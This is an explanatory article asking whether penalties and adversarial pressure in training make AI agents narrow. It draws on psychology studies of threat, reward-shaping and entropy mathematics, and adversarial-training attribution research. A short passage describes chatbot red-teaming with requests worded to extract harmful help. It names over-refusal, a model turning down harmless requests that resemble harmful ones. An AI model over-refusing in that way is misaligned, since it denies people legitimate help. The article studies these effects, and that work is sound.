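# Do penalties and adversarial pressure in training make AI agents narrow and inflexible?

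## What the question is and where it comes from

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by letting it act and giving it a number, called the reward, based on the results. Over many attempts, the agent becomes more likely to take actions that earned more reward and less likely to take those that earned less. Engineers use this method to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and, more recently, language models. To discourage an unwanted action, they attach a penalty to it, which is a negative number added to the reward. A related practice is to train the agent against something that searches for its weaknesses. The question is whether these practices produce agents that do few things, respond to few features of their surroundings and adapt badly when circumstances change. The suspicion comes from an old idea in psychology that threat narrows attention and makes behaviour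 less flexible.

In a made-up example, a simulated robot learning to carry cups across a room earns 1 point for each cup it delivers and loses 10 for each one it breaks. Early in training it breaks one cup in five, so it averages 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 points per carry. Standing still scores 0, so training makes the robot more likely to stand still, and soon it hardly moves. If it had kept practising until it broke only one cup in fifty, it would have averaged 0.78 points per carry, but a robot that never picks up a cup doesn't get better at carrying them. Language models penalised for wrong answers can become inactive in much the same way.

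The robot's policy is the rule by which it assigns a probability to each possible action, and here the rule is a neural network. Many training methods adjust the policy by the advantage of an action, meaning how much better or worse it turned out than the agent's average, and leave the raw reward aside. Suppose the robot carries half the time and stands still the other half. Its average is then −0.6 points. A delivered cup has an advantage of +1.6, a broken cup one of −9.4, and standing still, which achieved nothing, one of +0.6. A positive advantage makes an action more likely, so the robot learns to do nothing as if that were a modest success. (In work on language models, successful attempts used in this way go by the name of positive samples and failed ones by that of negative samples.)

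If we add 10 points to every outcome, including standing still, a broken cup earns 0, a delivered cup earns 11, and no reward is negative. The average reward also rises by 10, so every advantage stays the same and the robot still ends up standing in the corner. It does so because of the gap between the reward for a broken cup and the rewards for the alternatives, whether or not any reward is negative.

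### Penalties, adversaries and red teams

People use "punishing" a model to describe practices that work in very different ways. A penalty lowers the probability of something the agent did but gives no information about what would have been better.

Adversarial training changes the situations an agent trains on. It may leave the scoring unchanged, and it need not involve any negative reward. A program or a rival agent searches for inputs, opponents or environments that make the model fail, and the model then trains on those. For example, an image classifier might train on photographs with pixels altered just enough to fool it, and a board game player might train against an opponent that has learned to exploit its habits. This could even make an agent less narrow, since the adversary keeps producing situations that the agent would not otherwise meet.

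Red-teaming is the deliberate search for inputs that make a model misbehave. For a chatbot, these are often requests worded to extract harmful help. Developers then frequently train the model further on the successful attacks, with a refusal as the correct reply. In the simplest form of this training, the model learns to imitate a reply that someone else has written, with no penalty and no adversary while it trains. The risk specific to this training is over-refusal, where a model turns down a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

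Developers can combine all of these methods, for example by penalising a chatbot each time a second model finds a new way to trick it. A result from such a combination is weak evidence about which method caused it.

### Mice, cues and rigid organisations

Yerkes and Dodson (1908), in *The Relation of Strength of Stimulus to Rapidity of Habit-Formation*, trained forty mice to enter a white box and avoid a black one, where they received an electric shock. Each mouse had ten trials every morning until it made no mistakes for three days in a row. The most effective shock was weaker when the boxes were harder to tell apart. Yerkes and Dodson had expected stronger shocks to teach faster, up to the point of injury. This was roughly true when the boxes differed greatly in brightness, and the strongest of five shocks, 420 units on their scale, worked best. At medium difficulty, the best of three shocks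 was about 300 units, and mice learned more slowly with either a weaker or a stronger one. When the boxes looked nearly alike, the best shock was 195 units. Mice under strong shock chose as quickly as the others but less carefully.

Yerkes and Dodson tested only four mice at each shock strength in the easy and medium tasks and two in the hard one, and they did not measure arousal. The Yerkes-Dodson law now usually means an inverted U, in which performance rises with emotional arousal and then falls. Teigen (1994) recounts in *Yerkes-Dodson* that the original law related the strength of a stimulus to the formation of a habit.

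A mechanism for the inverted U came half a century later, when Easterbrook (1959) proposed in *The Effect of Emotion on Cue Utilization and the Organization of Behavior* that emotional arousal shrinks the range of cues an organism uses. The organism stops using peripheral cues, which are only occasionally or partly relevant, but keeps using central ones. Hanoch and Vitouch (2004), in *When less is more*, note that psychologists have widely used this idea to explain the curve. On this account, performance improves while the lost cues are distractions and worsens once they include cues the task needs. Difficult tasks need more cues, so performance on them starts to worsen at lower arousal.

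Easterbrook's proposal concerns what an organism notices. The claim that threat also makes behaviour habitual comes mostly from Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), who applied it to individuals, groups and organisations in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*. They argued that a threat to vital interests restricts information processing and concentrates control in fewer people, and that both changes make the best-learned response more likely. They based this on a review of earlier studies and collected no new data. A later review, *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis*, adds that habitual responses sometimes work well enough but tend to fail when the threat is large, new and unforeseen. The theory has been popular, but DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) find in *Old Habits Die Hard* that research citing it has often departed from its assumptions and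 has developed it little in four decades.

### People under threat

A blocked path is a good test of rigidity because the habitual route no longer works. Silston, Ochsner and Aly (2023), in *Threat impairs flexible use of a cognitive map*, had volunteers collect six objects from fixed places in a virtual maze. In the threat condition, a zombie-like predator roamed the maze, and each capture brought an electric shock to the wrist. Participants received an average of 15 to 18 shocks. After three rounds of practice, an obstacle sometimes appeared just as a participant was about to reach an object. One of the two detours was always shorter.

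In the first study, with 31 people, detours averaged 13.4 tiles under threat and 12.1 in a version of the maze that paid coins. The coins might have explained the difference, so the second study added a neutral maze. Detours averaged 14.4 tiles under threat and 12.0 in the neutral maze, and coins alone made no difference. In the third study, the comparison maze had a harmless hiker that moved exactly as the predator did, and detours still averaged 15.4 tiles under threat against 12.0 with the hiker.

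Silston and colleagues conclude that threat impairs the flexible use of a mental map. Their finding that threat lengthens detours seems fairly secure, but a specific effect on flexibility is less certain, because threat also lengthened ordinary routes, from 29.9 to 38.7 tiles in the first study. They argue that the effect is separate because the detour difference remained after they adjusted statistically for each person's ordinary route length. But ordinary route length predicted detour length poorly, so the adjustment could make little difference. They also acknowledge that the predator may have distracted people differently at an obstacle than on an open path.

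In *Humans perseverate on punishment avoidance goals in multigoal reinforcement learning*, Sharp, Russek and colleagues (2022) punished 192 online participants by taking away points that stood for money, which is much closer to a numerical penalty in a reward function than shocks or zombies are. On each of 160 trials, a participant chose between two actions, either of which might produce a gold circle, a black circle, both or neither, with probabilities that drifted over time. An on-screen instruction gave the goal for that trial. Under one goal, a gold circle won a point and a black circle counted for nothing. Under the other, a black circle lost a point and a gold circle counted for nothing. The goal switched on about four trials in ten.

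Participants often kept avoiding the black circle even when the screen showed that it was harmless. They used what they had learned about which action led to which circle, but applied it to a goal that no longer held. Sharp and colleagues call this goal perseveration, and found clear evidence of it for punishment but only suggestive evidence for reward. In simulations, a player that perseverated only on avoidance escaped as many punishments as a fully flexible one but collected less reward. The difference between punishment and reward is not certain, because the greater perseveration for punishment shrank to a trend when the researchers repeated the analysis on artificial data generated from their best-fitting model. They also report a link between perseveration and chronic worry, which they describe as preliminary.

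*Complex Decision-Making Under Threat* (Laycock, 2025), a doctoral thesis from the University of York, offers contrary evidence. Laycock objects that the threat in most experiments only distracts from the task, whereas the threat to a person escaping a fire depends on each decision. In one experiment of the first kind, which Laycock cites from Paret and Bublatzky, a background colour warned people of possible shocks, and they became slower to abandon a choice that had stopped being rewarded. Laycock instead built the danger into the choices. Participants in virtual reality picked doors, either to escape a collapsing building or simply to leave an office.

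In one experiment, each door brought gains and losses of distance from the danger, and the doors with the biggest immediate gains were the worst in the long run. The fifty people in the collapsing building did worse than the fifty in the office. A model fitted to their choices indicated that they switched doors more and reacted more strongly to gains, rather than repeating the same choice. In a further experiment, 100 people did a simpler task both with and without threat. The best door opened 70% of the time, the other two opened 30% of the time, and the best door changed after every 30 choices. Laycock predicted that threat would make people slower to learn from feedback, but the estimated learning rate, the weight a person gives to the latest outcome, was higher under threat (0.59) than without it (0.51). Threatened participants also seemed to stick more closely to whichever door they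 currently believed best, though the evidence for that was weaker. People opened about 54 doors in both versions, but this result is too uncertain to rule out a small effect of threat on the score.

If Laycock's distinction explains the conflict, it matters for machine learning, because a penalty results from the agent's own action, as danger does when the agent chooses a door that leads towards it. But the thesis did not compare the two kinds of threat within one experiment, and the studies differ in many other ways.

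### Why the analogy is only a starting point

Even unanimous findings about people would not settle the question for neural networks, because the human explanation depends on arousal. Easterbrook holds that people use fewer cues because of an emotional state, and Laycock defines a threatened state partly by heightened physiological arousal. In the gambling task, heart rates were about 101 beats per minute in the collapsing building and 95 in the office. A penalty term is a number in a calculation and involves no arousal. As the cup robot example illustrates, adding the same amount to every number until none is negative can leave the result unchanged.

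In Sharp and colleagues' task, the difference between a good and a bad outcome was one point under either goal, yet participants handled a possible loss less flexibly than a possible gain. Unlike people, a learner that scores each action against the average for the current goal would have no reason to treat the two differently.

The human and AI cases also differ in timing. Silston and colleagues measured people while the predator was in the maze. Penalties apply during an agent's training, and the finished policy usually runs without them, so any narrowness it shows must come from lasting changes to the network. Researchers have since run a Yerkes-Dodson study on language-model agents, but a curve of the same shape would not show that the cause is the same. If penalties narrow an agent, they do so through a separate mechanism, such as the cup robot's lack of practice, and the evidence has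 to come from measurements on agents.

### What counts as narrow

The closest measurement to Easterbrook's idea is attribution, a score for how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. Attribution is sparse when a few pixels or words account for most of the score. Sparse attribution is not necessarily bad. A classifier that recognises cows partly by the grass around them relies on a spurious feature, one that occurs with the right answer in training without causing it. If the classifier stops using the grass, it will be better at recognising cows on a beach, and its attributions may well become sparser.

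Entropy measures how spread out a policy's probabilities are. For probabilities *p* it is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, in bits. A policy that picks evenly among four actions has an entropy of 2 bits, while one that picks one action 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time has about 0.24 bits. Laycock estimated how closely people stuck to their preferred door, a quantity called inverse temperature. For given beliefs about the doors, a higher inverse temperature means lower entropy.

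Researchers often report a language model's pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of *k* attempts solves. A model that always solves the same 50 problems out of 100, and only those, has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@100 of 50%. Another model has a one-in-ten chance of solving any problem on each attempt. Its pass@1 is only 10%, but its pass@7 is 52%, higher than the first model's, and with 100 attempts it solves nearly every problem. Pass@1 measures reliability, while pass@k at large *k* reflects the variety of solutions within a model's reach.

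The remaining measures concern how agents handle change. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent met in training and those it meets later. The usual test is how far the agent's score falls when the shift occurs, and the blocked paths in the maze were one such test. Recovery is how much more training an agent needs to regain its score after its task or data change. Plasticity is a network's ability to keep learning after such changes. Reversal tasks like Laycock's, where the best door keeps changing, are the human counterpart, but people adjust during the task, while a network with fixed weights usually needs more training.

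An agent can be narrow by one of these measures and broad by another. The robot that stands still has almost no entropy, but its network may use the whole camera image. The model that always solves the same 50 problems has a pass@100 no higher than its pass@1, but it might still solve them when they are heavily reworded, in which case this distribution shift wouldn't hurt its performance. Laycock's threatened participants took up feedback faster and, if the weaker estimate holds, explored less. We therefore can't predict from a drop in entropy alone how an agent trained with penalties will do when its usual path is blocked.

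## What the mathematics says penalties and attacks should do

Adding 10 to every outcome left the cup robot standing in the corner, because training compared each outcome with the robot's current average, so the constant cancelled out. This happens only when training makes that comparison and every attempt has the same length. A constant does affect agents that learn in other ways or can end a task early, and a constant penalty should make some of them explore more.

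### Charging for every step

In a task that never ends, adding the same constant to every reward, such as a penalty of 1 per step, does not change which policy is best. Many agents pick the action with the highest estimated value, which is the total reward the agent can expect after taking that action. A reward *t* steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so distant rewards count for less. Adding *c* to every reward therefore raises every value by *c* + γ*c* + γ²*c* + …, which equals *c*/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and *c* = −1, every value drops by 100, and the ranking of the actions stays the same.

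The constant does change how the agent learns. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) analyses agents that estimate values with a neural network, whose estimates normally start near 0. Suppose two actions are worth 5 and 8, and the agent tries the worse one first. Its estimate for that action climbs towards 5 while its estimate for the other stays near 0. If the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate, it never finds the better one.

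With a charge of 1 per step, the two actions are worth −95 and −92. The estimate for the first action now falls below 0, so the untried action looks better and the agent switches. It keeps switching until its estimates are accurate enough to separate −92 from −95. A bonus of 1 per step has the opposite effect. The first action's estimate rises towards 105, and the untried action, still near 0, looks much worse. Sun and colleagues write that shifting the rewards is equivalent to changing the starting estimates. Here the charge is equivalent to starting every estimate at +100, and the bonus to starting every estimate at −100.

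This is the opposite of threat rigidity, since the agent that loses a point at every step is the one that explores. Sun and colleagues found that such a penalty sped up learning in a small maze. They recommend the bonus for agents that learn from a fixed record of past behaviour, because these agents can't test their guesses and so do better to avoid unfamiliar actions.

The argument holds only under narrow conditions. The penalty has to be large enough. At 0.01 per step, the values fall by only 1, and a tried action worth 4 still beats an untried one at 0. The estimates for untried actions also have to stay roughly where they started, but a network uses the same weights for many actions and situations, so lowering one estimate often lowers others too. Most importantly, the penalty has to apply equally to every action. A penalty for broken cups lowers the value of carrying cups but not the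 value of standing still.

### When the agent can leave early

If a task can end early, adding a constant *c* to the reward at each step favours some lengths of attempt over others. An attempt of *T* steps collects *c*(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) from the constant, or *cT* without discounting. Suppose a goal worth +10 lies 20 steps away, and an exit next to the starting point gives −5. Without a step penalty, the agent should walk to the goal. With a penalty of 1 per step, leaving at once is better, because it gives −5 while the walk gives 10 − 20 = −10. The two options are equal at a penalty of 0.75 per step. A bonus can instead reward delay. If each step earns 1 and the task allows 100 steps, an agent that delays reaching the goal until the last step earns 110, while one that goes straight there earns 30.

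An agent that heads for the exit looks much like the cup robot in its corner, but the remedy is different. More practice could have rescued the robot. The agent at the exit already has the best policy for the rewards it receives, and only different rewards will change what it does. (The same kind of comparison determines when a language model that loses points for wrong answers does best to say "I don't know".)

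Engineers can add guidance without this side effect by using potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. The engineers assign each situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, and add γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward whenever the agent moves from *s* to *s*′. Each potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so everything cancels except −Φ at the start, provided that every final situation has potential 0. In the example, suppose the potential is minus the number of steps to the goal, with no discounting. A step towards the goal then adds 1 to the reward and a step away subtracts 1. Walking to the goal adds 20 in all, and so does leaving by the exit, because the potential jumps from −20 to 0. The totals are now 30 and 15, which are still 15 apart. Penalties of this form can change what an agent tries while it learns, but they can't make giving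 up the best policy if it wasn't before.

### Punishing common acts and rare ones

Agents that adjust their probabilities directly need a different analysis. When a policy chooses among a fixed set of options, the network usually gives each option a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits *z* into probabilities by *p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ)/Σ exp(*z*ⱼ). Suppose the agent takes an action that has probability *p* and advantage *A*. A basic training step of size η changes that action's logit by η*A*(1 − *p*) and the logit of every other action *i* by −η*Ap*ᵢ. *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives the same rule for language models, where the options are tokens, the words or word fragments that a model produces one at a time.

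Suppose an agent chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and η is 1. The entropy is 0.90 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If the agent takes the first action and its advantage is +1, the logits change by +0.4, −0.3 and −0.1. The probabilities become 0.741, 0.184 and 0.075, and the entropy falls to 0.73. If the advantage is −1, the probabilities become 0.44, 0.44 and 0.12, and the entropy rises to 0.98.

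Now let the agent take the third action, with an advantage of −1. The logit of that action falls by 0.9, while the other two rise by 0.6 and 0.3. The probabilities become 0.71, 0.26 and 0.03, and the entropy drops to 0.69. This punishment narrows the policy slightly more than rewarding the favourite did. The full set of cases, all starting from 0.90, is:

| Action taken | Its probability | Entropy after a reward | Entropy after a punishment |
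|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Third | 0.1 | 1.08 | 0.69 |

Punishing a rare action narrows the policy because the action that was already most likely gains the most probability. The logit of each unpunished action rises by that action's own probability. In one example, the first action was twice as likely as the second before the agent was punished for taking a third. Afterwards, the first was 2.7 times as likely as the second, although the agent had taken neither.

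In *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization*, YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026) generalise this result to language models. They compare the probability of the sampled token with the sum of the squares of all the probabilities, which in the example is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. They prove that, for small steps, punishing a token whose probability is below this sum never raises entropy, and rewarding it never lowers entropy. The reverse holds for the most likely token. Punishing or rewarding any other token above the sum can either raise or lower entropy. For example, with probabilities of 0.14, 0.46 and 0.40, the sum is 0.39, and punishing the third token lowers entropy slightly. YSS and colleagues consider such cases rare in practice, and when they trained language models on one class of token at a time, entropy moved in the predicted directions.

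The proofs cover small steps, and the table uses a step size (η) of 1, which is not small. This is why one entry seems to break the rule, with entropy falling slightly to 0.89 after a reward for the second action. With η at 0.1, the same reward raises the entropy to 0.92.

*On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) derives a different cut-off, exp(−*H*), where *H* is the entropy in nats. In the example, this is 0.41. It differs because this analysis changes a single logit and lets the other actions gain or lose probability in proportion to what they already have. Only the first action has a probability above either cut-off.

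If these results hold for whole training runs, the effect of a penalty should change as training proceeds. When an agent habitually makes a mistake, penalizing it should make the agent's behavior more varied, at least at first. Once the mistake is rare, each further penalty should mostly reinforce whatever the agent already does most often.

### Does learning from failure keep a policy broad?

*EntroPIC* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) states a simpler rule for cases where every answer is either right or wrong and the average advantage is zero: training only on successes lowers entropy, and training only on failures raises it. The table contradicts this as a general law, since it shows that a punishment can move entropy either way.

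The proof mistakenly assigns the same positive advantage to every action, including the wrong ones. The average advantage would then be positive, but the rule requires it to be zero. Equal advantages would also leave the logits unchanged on average, according to the update formula that Yang and colleagues derive in their next proof.

Suppose only the first of the three actions is right. A success counts as +1 and a failure as −1. The agent takes the first action 60% of the time, so training on successes alone changes the logits on average by 0.6 × (0.4, −0.3, −0.1) = (0.24, −0.18, −0.06). When it trains on failures alone, the second action contributes 0.3 × (0.6, −0.7, 0.1) and the third contributes 0.1 × (0.6, 0.3, −0.9). These add up to the same change, (0.24, −0.18, −0.06). Both kinds of training therefore lower the entropy to 0.80. If only the third action is right, the two changes are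 again equal, and both raise the entropy to 0.92.

This agreement arises because the changes would cancel on average if training gave every sampled action the same weight, right or wrong. Rewarding successes and rewarding failures therefore push the policy in opposite directions, so penalizing failures pushes it in the same direction as rewarding successes. The same holds for whole answers made of many tokens. On average, then, whether a step narrows the policy depends on how likely the right answers already were, not on whether the step learns from successes or failures.

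Experiments on language models do find differences between the two kinds of training, and Yang and colleagues proposed their rule to explain such results. The differences must come from something a single average step leaves out. Real training uses a few attempts per problem, may weight successes and failures unequally, takes many steps, and often uses answers from an earlier version of the model.

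### Baselines and old samples

The baseline is the number that training subtracts from the reward to get the advantage. For the cup robot, it was the average reward. If the baseline is fixed instead, adding *c* to every reward has the same effect as lowering the baseline by *c*. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) restates the known result that this shift doesn't change the average training step, as long as the agent learns from its own current behaviour. But each actual step depends on what the agent happened to do, so it can differ from the average.

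Suppose three actions always earn 3, 2 and 1. With a baseline of 0, every advantage is positive, so whichever action the agent tries first becomes more likely, even if it is the worst. A baseline of 4 makes every advantage negative, so whatever the agent tries becomes less likely. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) calls the first pattern committal behaviour and describes the agent in the second as second-guessing itself. In natural policy gradient, which rescales each step according to how much it changes the policy, the baseline that minimises random variation can leave an agent stuck on an inferior action, while some higher baselines guarantee that it reaches the best one.

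*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) measures commitment by the committal rate, which is how fast the probability of all other actions shrinks if the agent draws the same action at every step. If that probability shrinks like 1/*t*² after *t* steps, the chances of trying another action add up to a finite number, and the agent may never leave its first choice. If it shrinks like 1/*t*, the chances add up without limit. Using the policy's average reward as the baseline reduces commitment and allows natural policy gradient to reliably reach the best policy.

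The prediction for agents with a fixed baseline therefore matches the one Sun and colleagues make for agents that estimate values. A penalty on every action encourages variety, but a bonus on every action can lock in an early habit, so an agent can become narrow without any negative reward.

Penalties can narrow a policy further when training reuses old samples. To save computation, developers often store a batch of attempts and take several training steps on it, although the policy has changed since it produced them. If the batch contains the third action from the earlier example and training punishes it three times in a row, the probability of the favourite rises from 0.6 to 0.71, then 0.80, then 0.89, and the entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.36. An agent that sampled afresh before each step would rarely receive all three punishments, because it would take the third action less than 3% of the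 time after the first and about once in 180 tries after the second.

Developers usually limit how far training on stored attempts can move a policy. *BAPO* (2025) reports that entropy collapsed faster when the researchers relaxed these limits to include more unlikely tokens from failed answers. YSS and colleagues also cite Ren and Sutherland's finding that negative training on old samples can squeeze a model's probabilities into a single peak.

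The baseline is no longer neutral when training on stored data either. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* shows that shifting it can add a pull towards imitating the policy that produced the data. Lowering the baseline does this because it adds the same positive amount to every advantage. Raising it would push the policy away from the actions in the data.

These calculations all assume that training can change the logits in one situation without changing those in any other. A real network computes all its logits from shared weights, so a punishment in one situation also changes what the agent does in others. The formulas can't predict which other situations the punishment will affect.

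### Attackers who alter the input

Easterbrook's claim was about the cues an organism uses, and none of the above addresses it. The closest mathematics is the study of adversarial training, where the simplest case is a linear classifier. It multiplies each input feature *x*ᵢ by a weight *w*ᵢ and adds the results to get a score *w*·*x*. A positive score means one class and a negative score the other. If *y* is the correct class, written as +1 or −1, then *y*(*w*·*x*) is the margin, which is positive when the classifier is right.

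If an attacker can change every feature by up to ε, the most harmful attack moves each one by the full ε in the direction that lowers the margin. This reduces the margin by ε|*w*ᵢ| for each feature, so the worst-case margin is *y*(*w*·*x*) − ε‖*w*‖₁, where ‖*w*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, use this expression to show which features adversarial training discards. They define the strength of a feature as the average of *yx*ᵢ, which measures how well it goes with the correct class. A feature of strength *a* with a positive weight *w*ᵢ adds *w*ᵢ*a* to the average margin and the attack subtracts *w*ᵢε, so the classifier is better off without the feature if *a* is less than ε.

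Suppose ε is 0.1, and the classifier has one feature of strength 1.0 and fifty of strength 0.05, each with a weight of 1. Without an attacker, the average margin is 1.0 + 50 × 0.05 = 3.5, and the weak features supply 2.5 of it. The attacker takes 0.1 from each of the 51 features, or 5.1 in total, which leaves −1.6. If the classifier drops all fifty weak features, its average margin under attack is 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9.

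The dropped features were useful. In this example, the noise is normally distributed and independent across features, with a standard deviation of 1 for the strong feature and 0.2 for each weak one. With two equally common classes, the best classifier for untouched inputs uses all 51 features and gets 98% of cases right, but the attacker reduces this to 14%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 84% right on untouched inputs and 82% under attack. Dropping the weak features closely resembles losing peripheral cues while keeping the central one, but it doesn't require arousal, and it is the correct response when an attacker is present. The classifier that drops them does worse when there is no attacker, or when the strong feature stops working and the weak ones could have replaced it.

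Chalasani and colleagues prove a more limited result than the example suggests. Their theorem covers only one-layer networks, and it describes the average training step without establishing where training ends. It also assumes that, within each class, the group of features in question is independent of the rest. Under these conditions, the weights of a group of weak features shrink on average, and they shrink faster the further the features' strength falls below ε. But when a feature's weight is exactly zero, the attacker gains nothing by changing that feature, so the next step moves the weight away from zero in the direction of the feature's strength. The weights of weak features may therefore hover near zero instead of settling at exactly zero.

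Chalasani and colleagues measure attribution with integrated gradients, a method that gradually changes the input from a reference point to its actual value and credits each feature with its share of the resulting change in output. In a one-layer network, each feature's share is proportional to its weight times the amount it changed, so features with tiny weights get tiny attributions. They also prove that, for one-layer networks, adversarial training is equivalent to ordinary training with an added penalty on changes in attributions when the input changes slightly.

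Networks with a hidden layer have no single weight per feature, so Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, use the gradient instead, which measures how sensitive the output is to each input at a given point. They let the number of training examples and the number of neurons grow while ε shrinks towards zero at a suitable rate. In that limit, training selects a classifier with the lowest achievable average loss and, if several achieve it, favours one with a small total sensitivity, with an allowance for the complexity of the network. For a linear classifier, the total sensitivity is again ‖*w*‖₁.

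In the limit, sparsity only decides between equally accurate solutions, so it doesn't reduce accuracy as it does in the example with 51 features. With a fixed ε, as in practice, accuracy can fall. Lunk and colleagues also have to shrink weight decay, a standard pressure towards small weights, in step with ε. They analyse a close variant of adversarial training that matches the original only for particular loss functions, and they have no proof for deeper networks.

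The kind of attacker matters as much as the kind of network. Suppose the attacker can move the whole input a straight-line distance of at most ε, instead of moving every feature by ε. The margin then falls by ε times the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Small weights add very little to that total. In the example, keeping the strong feature's weight at 1 and giving each weak feature a weight of 0.1 adds 0.25 to the average margin, while the attack takes away only about 0.02 more than before, so the classifier should keep all fifty. Consistent with this, Lunk and colleagues found no increase in sparsity when they trained networks against this type of attacker.

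Attackers in other settings fit neither description. A person who rewrites a request to get past a chatbot's refusals changes some words completely and leaves others alone, and a rival in a board game changes the positions the agent has to play. Neither attacker adds a small disturbance to every feature at once, so the argument for sparsity is no reason to expect training against them to reduce the number of cues an agent uses.

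## Which inputs adversarially trained networks rely on

The sparsity proofs cover only networks with one or two layers, but attributions measured in much deeper image classifiers mostly agree with them. When a classifier is trained against an attacker who can change every pixel slightly, a smaller share of the pixels accounts for most of its output. It is less clear whether the network keeps the right pixels, and this depends partly on how the attacker's changes are limited. An ℓ∞ limit caps how far each pixel can change, while an ℓ2 limit caps the straight-line distance between the original and altered images.

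### Computing and scoring an attribution

The simplest attribution method is a gradient saliency map. It assigns each pixel the derivative ∂*F*/∂*x*ᵢ, the rate at which the network's score *F* for a class changes as that pixel changes. The derivative only captures the effect of small changes to the image. Suppose *F* equals the brightness of one pixel up to 1 and stays at 1 for any higher brightness. At a brightness of 2, the gradient is zero, even though turning the pixel black would reduce the score to 0.

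Integrated gradients avoids this problem by averaging the gradient along the straight path from a reference image *u* to the actual image *x*. The attribution of pixel *i* is

(*x*ᵢ − *u*ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂ᵢ*F*(*u* + α(*x* − *u*)) dα.

If the pixel's reference value is 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The pixel therefore gets an attribution of 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole score. With a black reference image, however, the method gives every black pixel an attribution of zero, even if the network relies on that pixel being black.

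Most of the studies below score sparsity with the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. If the sizes of the attributions in increasing order are φ₁ to φₙ, the index is

(1/*n*) × (*n* + 1 − 2 Σ(*n* + 1 − *i*)φᵢ / Σφᵢ).

The index is 0 when four pixels have equal attributions and 0.75 when one of the four has all the attribution. In general, if a share *p* of the pixels splits the total evenly and the rest get nothing, the index is 1 − *p*. An index of 0.9 therefore means the attributions are as unequal as if 10% of the pixels split the total evenly.

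A cruder score, the share of gradients below a fixed threshold, can mislead because adversarial training makes all the gradients smaller. Chen, Dong and Xie (2023), in *Releasing Inequality Phenomena in L∞-Adversarial Training via Input Gradient Distillation*, found that adversarial training cut the gradients' total size to about 2% of the ordinary level on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Many more gradients then fall below the threshold, even if the network spreads its sensitivity over the pixels as before. The Gini index doesn't change when every attribution shrinks by the same factor.

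### How much sparser the attributions become

In work first released in 2018, Chalasani and colleagues compared adversarial training with ℓ1 regularisation, a standard method that makes weights sparse by penalising the sum of their absolute values. They used three image datasets and two tabular datasets, one about mushrooms and one about spam email. The table below shows how much each method raised the Gini index of integrated gradients compared with ordinary training, and how much it reduced accuracy.

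| Dataset | Gini rise, adversarial | Gini rise, ℓ1 | Accuracy lost, adversarial | Accuracy lost, ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.06 | 0.004 | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.06 | 0.008 | 4.7% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.081 | 0.022 | 0.57% | 1.51% |
| Mushroom | 0.06 | 0.06 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Spambase | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.9% | 0.1% |

Adversarial training and ℓ1 regularisation raised the sparsity index by nearly the same amount on the tabular data, where Chalasani and colleagues used one-layer models. This makes sense because a feature's attribution in such a model is proportional to its weight. In the deeper image networks, adversarial training raised the index several times as much as ℓ1 regularisation did, so sparse attributions there don't seem to require sparse weights.

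The effect can be much larger on bigger images. With the same type of network, Chen and colleagues measured a rise from 0.530 to 0.666 on the small photographs of CIFAR-100, and from 0.544 to 0.933 on the larger ones of ImageNet-100. The second rise is equivalent to going from an even split among 46% of the pixels to an even split among 7%. Accuracy on untouched ImageNet-100 images also fell from 87% to 71%, a larger loss than Chalasani and colleagues had found.

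Lunk and colleagues found that gradients became sparser as the attack budget ε increased, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Even a budget small enough to leave accuracy about the same made them sparser. Most of the ImageNet network's gradients were very close to zero, but few were exactly zero. The paper's simplest experiment illustrates why training against an ℓ2 attacker doesn't make gradients sparser. The researchers scattered points on a plane and randomly labeled those in a central square, so every boundary through the square was equally accurate. Ordinary training produced a jagged boundary there. ℓ∞ training produced one that ran mostly parallel to the axes, so at most places it depended on only one of the two coordinates. ℓ2 training produced a roughly diagonal boundary, which depended on both.

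The theorem behind this explanation requires ε to shrink more slowly than 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of training examples. For example, ε can be *n*^(−1/3) when there are as many neurons as examples, which gives an ε of 0.1 for a thousand examples and 0.01 for a million. The theorem does not cover the deep networks in the experiments, but their results fit the explanation.

Closer to the theorem's setting, Lunk and colleagues trained two-layer networks to tell frogs from ships. They measured Hoyer sparsity, which is 0 when all gradients are equally large and 1 when only one is nonzero. Adversarial training raised it from 0.12 to 0.20. For images of this size, that is roughly like going from gradients spread evenly over 78% of the inputs to gradients spread evenly over 65%, a modest narrowing compared with that on ImageNet-100.

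### Noise ignored or information lost

A sparse map can mean that the network ignores noise or that it no longer uses helpful information. To tell which, researchers have to disturb the inputs and measure how accuracy changes.

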